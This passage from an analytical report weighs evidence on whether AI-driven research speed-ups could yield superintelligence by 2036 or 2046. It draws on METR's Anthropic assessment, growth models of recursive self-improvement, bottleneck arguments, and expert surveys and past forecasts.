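| 1.4 times | 1.18 times | 1.32 times |
| 2 times | 1.44 times | 1.8 times |

If the pace stayed constant, eight years of progress would take about 6.8 years with the smallest of these contributions from AI and 4.4 years with the largest. This calculation doesn't test whether the pace will stay constant or whether faster AI research produces expertise in other fields, which Tadepalli also doubts. METR's figure of two is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. Its figure of 80% is much less certain, and a share of about half seems just as plausible.

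### How errors would show

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they were new to the tools. Anthropic's staff are hardly new to them, but a survey can go wrong in other ways. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a no. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) also distinguishes between speed and value. Someone who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but has added little value if the project didn't need a dashboard.

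| Possible error | How it would show |
|---|---|
| Staff overestimate their own gains | Estimates fall when a survey asks what they would give up for AI, or when someone times their work |
| Companies train for the benchmarks | Scores rise much faster than performance on new, unpublished tasks |
| The starting period was unusually slow | The acceleration shrinks when the comparison covers more years or more companies |
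| Redactions hide weak evidence | A second evaluator with the same access reaches a different answer |

The first and third signs have already appeared, in OpenAI's survey and in METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers. The second is harder to detect because Anthropic's models are reaching the top scores on many existing tests, which then can't measure further improvement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite the redactions. Readers can partly check this finding without seeing the private evidence. If the faster pace is real and lasting, Anthropic's models should keep improving at about that pace through 2027 on tests written after the assessment. If METR mistook a single jump for a trend, the pace should fall back towards the old one.

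## Working out whether the speed-up feeds itself or runs into limits

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

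Good's "unquestionably" goes too far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain halves each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Good's argument. An explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if the process depends on something the machines can't speed up.

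People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong it has to be to count. Cunningham and colleagues use a clearer term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for progress that would keep getting faster even if developers stopped adding people and chips.

### A simple growth model

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how economists have adapted it to AI that does its own research. Let A stand for software quality, measured by how much AI work a developer can get from a given number of chips. Then:

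growth rate of A = constant × (research labour)^a ÷ A^b

The exponent a describes how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, better software means proportionally more research labour. Labour then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes:

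growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

Each doubling of the software's quality takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| a | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many more doublings in the two years after the tenth, which nobody takes literally. In the last row, the tenth doubling alone takes six and a half years.

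An a of 1.2 is above Jones's usual limit, but it could arise if better software made AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. Progress can also accelerate with a lower a. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Researchers can measure the exponents only roughly, and small differences in them lead to very different outcomes. The exponents can also change as the software improves, so we can't tell from today's values whether an explosion will happen.

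The formula also doesn't show how long each round of improvement takes. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. If AI kept doubling computer speeds, and faster computers made the AI work faster, the doublings might take two years, then one year, then six months, with speed reaching infinity after four years. Real rounds probably have a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but a new pretraining method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick rounds would soon run out of improvements unless the slow ones kept up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats growth that is very fast but never reaches infinity as the more likely outcome.

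A superintelligence by 2036 doesn't require an explosion anyway. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

### The best current estimate

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, estimated in September 2026 how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Better methods have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given standard to about a third each year, so software quality has tripled yearly. Research effort, counting people and chips, has also grown about threefold a year. So each doubling of software quality has taken about one doubling of effort, which means that a and b are about equal.
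2. Doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity. That works out at about 15% for each point.

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

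At 9%, each improvement eventually leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and so on, so the total comes to roughly two and a half times the original improvement. If each improvement led to one at least as large as itself, the total would grow without limit.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research speeds up by less than staff productivity does. But 9% per point is an average, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at about 12 times, triple the earlier figure. If both figures were right and the models had gained fewer than eight points in between, each point would have been worth more than 15%. Tadepalli's objections to the October polls are a good reason not to rely on that estimate.

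The first step is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues put improvement in pretraining methods at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts improvement across all stages of training at tenfold. Keeping the other numbers the same gives these thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in software | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
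| 10-fold | 7% |

If Ho is right, a gain of 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that it does not yet do so is therefore a reasonable but fragile best guess. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any of the possible limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Scarce chips for experiments

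Their calculation combines people, AI and chips into a single measure of effort, but AI could multiply the labour while chips for experiments stay scarce. Suppose a is 1.2 when labour and chips grow together, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If only labour grows, its 55% weight in Greenblatt's model lowers a to 0.66 (0.55 × 1.2). Each doubling then takes 1.27 times as long as the last, so the shortage of chips makes progress slow down instead of speeding up.

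Experiments use most of the computing at AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research computing to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. Nobody knows how well extra thinking can replace this computing. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, studied how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Companies could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, though varying AI labour instead of human labour could cut the cost.

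A better training method may also need a larger data centre before it helps. Gundlach and colleagues found that methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold a year for small ones. An AI that invented ten years' worth of methods in a month might have to wait for someone to build data centres large enough to use them.

One reply is that better AI will pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does work worth $20 or even $200. Investors would spend heavily on making more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could design better chips and help to produce them, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop stalled.

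These feedback loops depend on factories and power stations, so they would start slowly. Local opposition could also hold them back, as it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips for experiments is therefore a stronger reason to doubt superintelligence by 2036 than by 2046.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued in September that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up his reasons:

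- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
- Returns diminish, so each increase in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress therefore takes exponentially more computing and money.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, his range would mean a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of their 0.6. Each index point would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, and all 16 points together would multiply it by 1.3 to 1.6. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's staff surveys could easily believe a gain that small. Tadepalli derived a gain of about 1.3-fold from OpenAI's survey, although that covered only the change since GPT-5.2.

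METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which contradicts the last of Naam's four reasons, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. The finding does not refute the second and third. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had required more research spending. The doubling also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic kept adding people and chips.

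But the doubling makes Naam's estimate of the loop's strength look too low. At a ratio of 0.2, the series of improvements adds up to 1.25, so AI could raise the pace by at most a quarter. The two estimates based on METR's doubling put the pace at 1.44 or 1.8 times the old one. If AI alone accounts for that, the ratio must be at least about 0.3 or 0.45, and the loop would have to be two or three times as strong to sustain itself. The comparison is rough because METR measured performance on benchmarks, while Naam was writing about the whole research process.

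OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share started very small, but a company short of chips probably wouldn't have increased it that much if AI still contributed as little to research as it had a year earlier.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubted that running many agents in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows that parallel agents can do this for problems with checkable answers. But as Hutter argued, adding individuals doesn't make any of them more intelligent.

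A reader could accept Naam's whole case and still expect superintelligence by 2046, because he argues only against a sudden explosion soon. He expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

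### The weakest-link limit

Making most of a job much faster may barely speed up the whole, because the remaining part takes as long as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole would be only 10 times faster, and any further speed-up would have to come from the other 10%.

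The slow part is often much larger than a tenth. The durations in this table are invented but realistic:

| Project | Work that AI does 100 times faster | Work that takes as long as before | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug | 3 years of research and paperwork | 7 years of trials in patients | 1.4 times |
| A data centre | 6 months of design | 2½ years of permits and construction | 1.2 times |
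| A new AI model | 16 weeks of research and coding | 4 weeks of decisions by managers | 4.8 times |

People who expect fast progress reply that the amount of slow work isn't fixed. An AI with better judgement about drugs would send fewer bad ones to trial. Halving the slow tenth of the work in Amdahl's example would raise the overall speed-up from 9 times to 17 times. Robots might shorten construction, and managers could let AI approve its own successors, though they would lose control of what they were building. Some delays, such as waiting for a drug's long-term side effects to appear, are much harder to avoid.

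The formula also applies to AI research, where the slow part includes training runs and experiments. The need for data centres and managers' decisions could stop a company from building a superintelligence, but drug trials don't, even though they slow down medicine.

Economists often apply the weakest-link limit to growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI's capabilities are already exploding, yet consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, with a baseline of 4% to 5%. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, observes that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold without changing human life in proportion, because people still have to find ways to use it for things they care about. Both arguments are persuasive about the economy, but a superintelligence could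 exist while the economy was growing at 4%.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks does not automate whole processes. A hospital discharging an elderly patient has to write a letter, check her medicines and book transport, and an AI could do all three in a minute. But she may still wait four days for a place in a care home, and a doctor has to take responsibility for sending her there. AI research is also a process. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers.

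The best answer to Narayanan is that people redesign processes around new technology. Factory owners who first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, although this took decades. AI may also learn to run the whole process, including the exceptions and the handovers between tasks. A system that surpassed the best hospital managers could do that, so Narayanan's argument can't rule one out. But it is a good reason to expect slow adoption, and to doubt that a model can do a job merely because it scores well on the job's tasks.

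### From AI research to every field

Even if the loop is strong and the bottlenecks are mild, it leads first to a superhuman AI researcher. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also covers medicine, diplomacy and practically everything else. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from the first to the second mostly takes further AI research. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines dispute this step because they expect bottlenecks outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's report on Anthropic provides no evidence on whether they are right, so it shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

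Cunningham and colleagues model the same worry by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so a company's AI could improve its own training methods faster and faster while getting better only slowly at settling labour disputes.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that the choice of measure can make progress look like an explosion on a graph. If a model's error rate on routine computer work falls to zero, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. The model may still be poor at work that the test left out.

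The most detailed reply, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that advances in AI are rarely confined to the problem that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to work for images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many fields. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job, but it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything.

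Patel accepts that data is a large part of progress, but he thinks AI researchers can improve it without knowing other fields. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text, work that an automated researcher could also do.

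This is good evidence about knowledge that people have written down, but weaker evidence about knowledge they haven't. If the records don't contain how an experienced midwife recognises trouble, no filter can recover it. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year on examples from experts, which they would be unlikely to do if filtering were enough.

A stronger version of Patel's reply concerns how much data a machine needs. A human specialist becomes an expert from the cases of a single career. If automated researchers invented a method that learned as efficiently, a machine could train in a hospital like any junior doctor, and thousands of copies could do so at once. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might find such a method by chance while trying to raise its scores. Patel suggests measuring progress towards it by how quickly a model masters a video game it has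 never seen. Researchers can run that test thousands of times a day, so it is well suited to automated research. The disagreement is largely about whether such a method can be found by trying many variations, or needs a kind of idea that AI has not yet produced.

The time this step takes affects the two deadlines differently. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2030 and gaining enough experience in the slowest field takes another eight years. AI can learn the other fields at the same time, so the total delay is eight years. Superintelligence would arrive in 2038, too late for the ten-year version of the claim but well within the twenty-year version.

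### Thorstad on growth and Williams on speed

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, fail to overcome the case for scepticism.

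One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find, and his example is Moore's law. Chips doubled in power about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one leading estimate the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

In the growth model, though, this example favours acceleration. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only a little over four. If AI running on those chips had done the research, each doubling in their power would have doubled the number of researchers, so labour would have doubled 21 times when about four doublings were enough. With an a of 1, b would be only about 0.2.

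Thorstad could fairly answer that chip research also needed expensive factories, which extra researchers don't provide. Research may also improve software less than it improved chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a and b are about equal for AI software, and some kinds of improvement have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient in that respect.

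It is also unclear what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" would mean. A chess program's Elo rating may rise by the same amount each year while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by a constant factor, and both describe the same progress. Bostrom's definition requires only a machine much better than the best humans, and ten or twenty years is slower than the explosion Thorstad rejects. His critique is strong against confident predictions of a sudden explosion, but the claim about 2036 and 2046 could be true even if he is right.

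The philosopher Dan Williams shares many of these doubts but thinks sceptics often take too much comfort from them. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) examines three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will soon transform the world. Each makes a claim about the direction of change, its speed and its scale. Williams knows of no decisive argument against any of them. He says the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than enthusiasts expect.

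That is fair, and it should worry anyone who ignores superintelligence because they think the loop is weak. But software could keep improving and still not reach superintelligence within ten to twenty years. In the slow row of the growth model, where a is 0.7, software quality would double only five times by 2036 and eight times by 2046, if the first doubling took a year and nobody added any chips. Eight doublings would make the software 256 times as efficient as it is today, but nobody knows whether that would be enough for a superintelligence.

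## Checking the claim against surveys and past forecasts

A forecast built from separate premises can give a date that is too early because it leaves out a step nobody has thought of, or too late because it counts one difficulty twice, as could happen with judgement and emotion-like control. Comparing it with other people's forecasts, and with how earlier forecasts turned out, can expose either mistake, because neither comparison requires a correct list of steps.

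### What researchers say when asked

Few surveys have covered superintelligence directly, and the best-known of them is more than a decade old. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies to 549 invitations sent in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom first asked about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that such a machine would exist by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

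They then asked how soon afterwards a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. If the probabilities rise evenly between the dates, combining the answers to the two questions gives a crude forecast of about an 11% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and 24% by 2046. No respondent gave those figures, and medians from different questions may not match any one person's view.

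The largest survey asked when machines will outperform people at every task, which is a different milestone from superintelligence. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, their answers put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A survey the year before, done before ChatGPT came out, had put the 50% date at 2060.

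The newest figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, and at that stage most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

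- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by about 2057.

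Superintelligence requires more than matching a good professional, so experts who answer this way should give it less than a 20% chance by 2036. But the panel's definition of AGI requires it to be on sale at a reasonable price, so a company could have a superintelligence in its laboratory before anything met that definition.

### How wording and selection move the answers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and the estimates varied with who was asked. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, while the 100 most cited authors in AI gave 50%. The conference attendees were also more likely to respond. 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. A survey that relied on the people most eager to discuss AGI would have made the field look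 much more confident.

Wording can matter even more. In the AI Impacts survey, the median dates for AI to outperform people at every task and to automate every occupation were 69 years apart.

Survey results also depend on how analysts summarise the answers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean date for a 50% chance to 2081, against a median of 2040. Both figures leave out the seven people who answered "never". The AI Impacts respondents each gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and both steps require judgement.

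The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own questions. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and it reported a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario as if it were a probability. But panellists had predicted how the panel would vote on which scenario came closest to reality. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it, could have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress quite likely. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

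### Forecasts that came too early

Some of AI's founders made bad predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That same year, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the century ended. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, lists all of these.

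Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which is still ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a much older example. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

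Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied past predictions of human-level AI and found that they tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the recent shift in surveys reflects real progress or the same tendency.

If the habit explained everything, the expected date would move back by a year every year. The main surveys allow a rough test:

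| Survey | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better than humans | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The institute's definition of AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

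The three AI Impacts surveys don't fit the habit of always placing the date the same number of years away. Their date hardly moved in six years, then became 13 years earlier in one. The last two rows fit the habit closely, since the date became three years later after three years had passed, but the people and the milestone were different.

Older polls support the claim even less. In about 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 18% chose twenty years or less, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. At a conference in 2006, 100 of 123 participants said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Both polls are in Müller and Bostrom's paper.

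The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years represents people who publish predictions better than it does the whole profession. People who expect nothing for a century have little reason to announce it, and nobody collects their forecasts when they turn out wrong. A website of incorrect predictions also can't show what share of all predictions were incorrect.

### Forecasts that came too late

Since 2022, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. That year the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results, three of them scores on standard tests. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. For AI reaching the gold-medal standard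 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000.

Later panels also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

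In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored several groups of forecasters, including himself. The table gives examples from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
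| Most of the panel | Tasks of three hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | An unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", so sceptics have been wrong too.

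According to Todd, company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives similar people a much worse record, with one hit in five settled forecasts. Its misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then. Much of the difference comes from grading, since the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd considers it nearly right. Both samples are small, and the website selects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

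Todd also chose which forecasts to score, but the tournament results support the same conclusion, and he reports his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts midway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that scores rise in a straight line, but benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

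Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far. AI has therefore exceeded expectations on tests, and to some extent in revenue, but not yet in its effect on the wider economy.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contains dozens of checkable claims, which is unusual for such an aggressive forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026 they revised that to about 75%.

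The end of 2027 was about 33 months away when the story appeared. At 65% of the story's pace, the same progress would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75% it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training computation and staff to slow, so in February they put the last stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

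The results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The story predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software faults by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The story also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

Two of the people behind the story did the grading, and the result depended on how they averaged. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, would have given a mean of 75% in February too. The grade is still respectable, since someone who had dismissed the story in 2025 and expected the usual experts to be right would have done worse on most of these measures. But everything graded so far comes from the part of the story before AI takes over AI research, so a good score for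 2025 doesn't test the feedback loop that later produces superintelligence.

### What named forecasters expect now

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one of the shortest forecasts by a prominent researcher. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. He meant AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

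Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their forecasts are in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything, and beyond their control | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
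| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Patel expects AI to match the best experts, which falls short of Bostrom's standard of "much smarter". The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz is less confident about that date, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

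Erdil's forecast is the most surprising in the table. Although he is the sceptic in the debate, he gives AI about the same probability of beating every expert before 2029 as the median expert on the institute's panel gave a weaker milestone by 2039. The gap may be partly because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics. Other sceptics are harder to score. Thorstad, for example, gives no date in his case against an explosion.

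More facts about today's models may not bring together the two sides of the debate about AI's risks. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews. They found that people on opposite sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen next and what causes what.

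Forecasters also tend to revise their timelines in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks a group of them from 2023. Only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Some agreement is natural because they were reacting to the same news, but two changes of direction in about two years suggest that some of them overreact. Patel would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz thinks the latest changes are in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also says that many of them should have changed their forecasts months sooner, when the companies first described how fast they were progressing.

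### How much an old failure or a recent success should count

The chance of superintelligence in the next twenty years can be estimated from the record of failure alone. The past sixty years contain three twenty-year periods. As far as people knew at the time, superintelligence could have arrived in any of them, but it never did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. This gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%.

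That answer is sensible for anyone who thinks 2026 is like 1966, but the fastest computers of Simon's day were millions of times slower than even Moravec's lowest estimate for the brain, and no program could hold a conversation about an ordinary subject, let alone prove a famous conjecture. Simon's failure is much better evidence that a leading expert can overlook an entire problem, as he did with the difficulty of seeing and moving, than it is about how long today's methods need. His oversight should count against anyone who is nearly certain that the four premises are enough.

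Recent forecasting successes deserve a lot of weight for the next two or three years, on the kinds of work where forecasts have already been scored, and less over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether such scores lead to AI that transforms the economy. Extending the current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters in the tournament, but no one has a trend line for superintelligence to extend.

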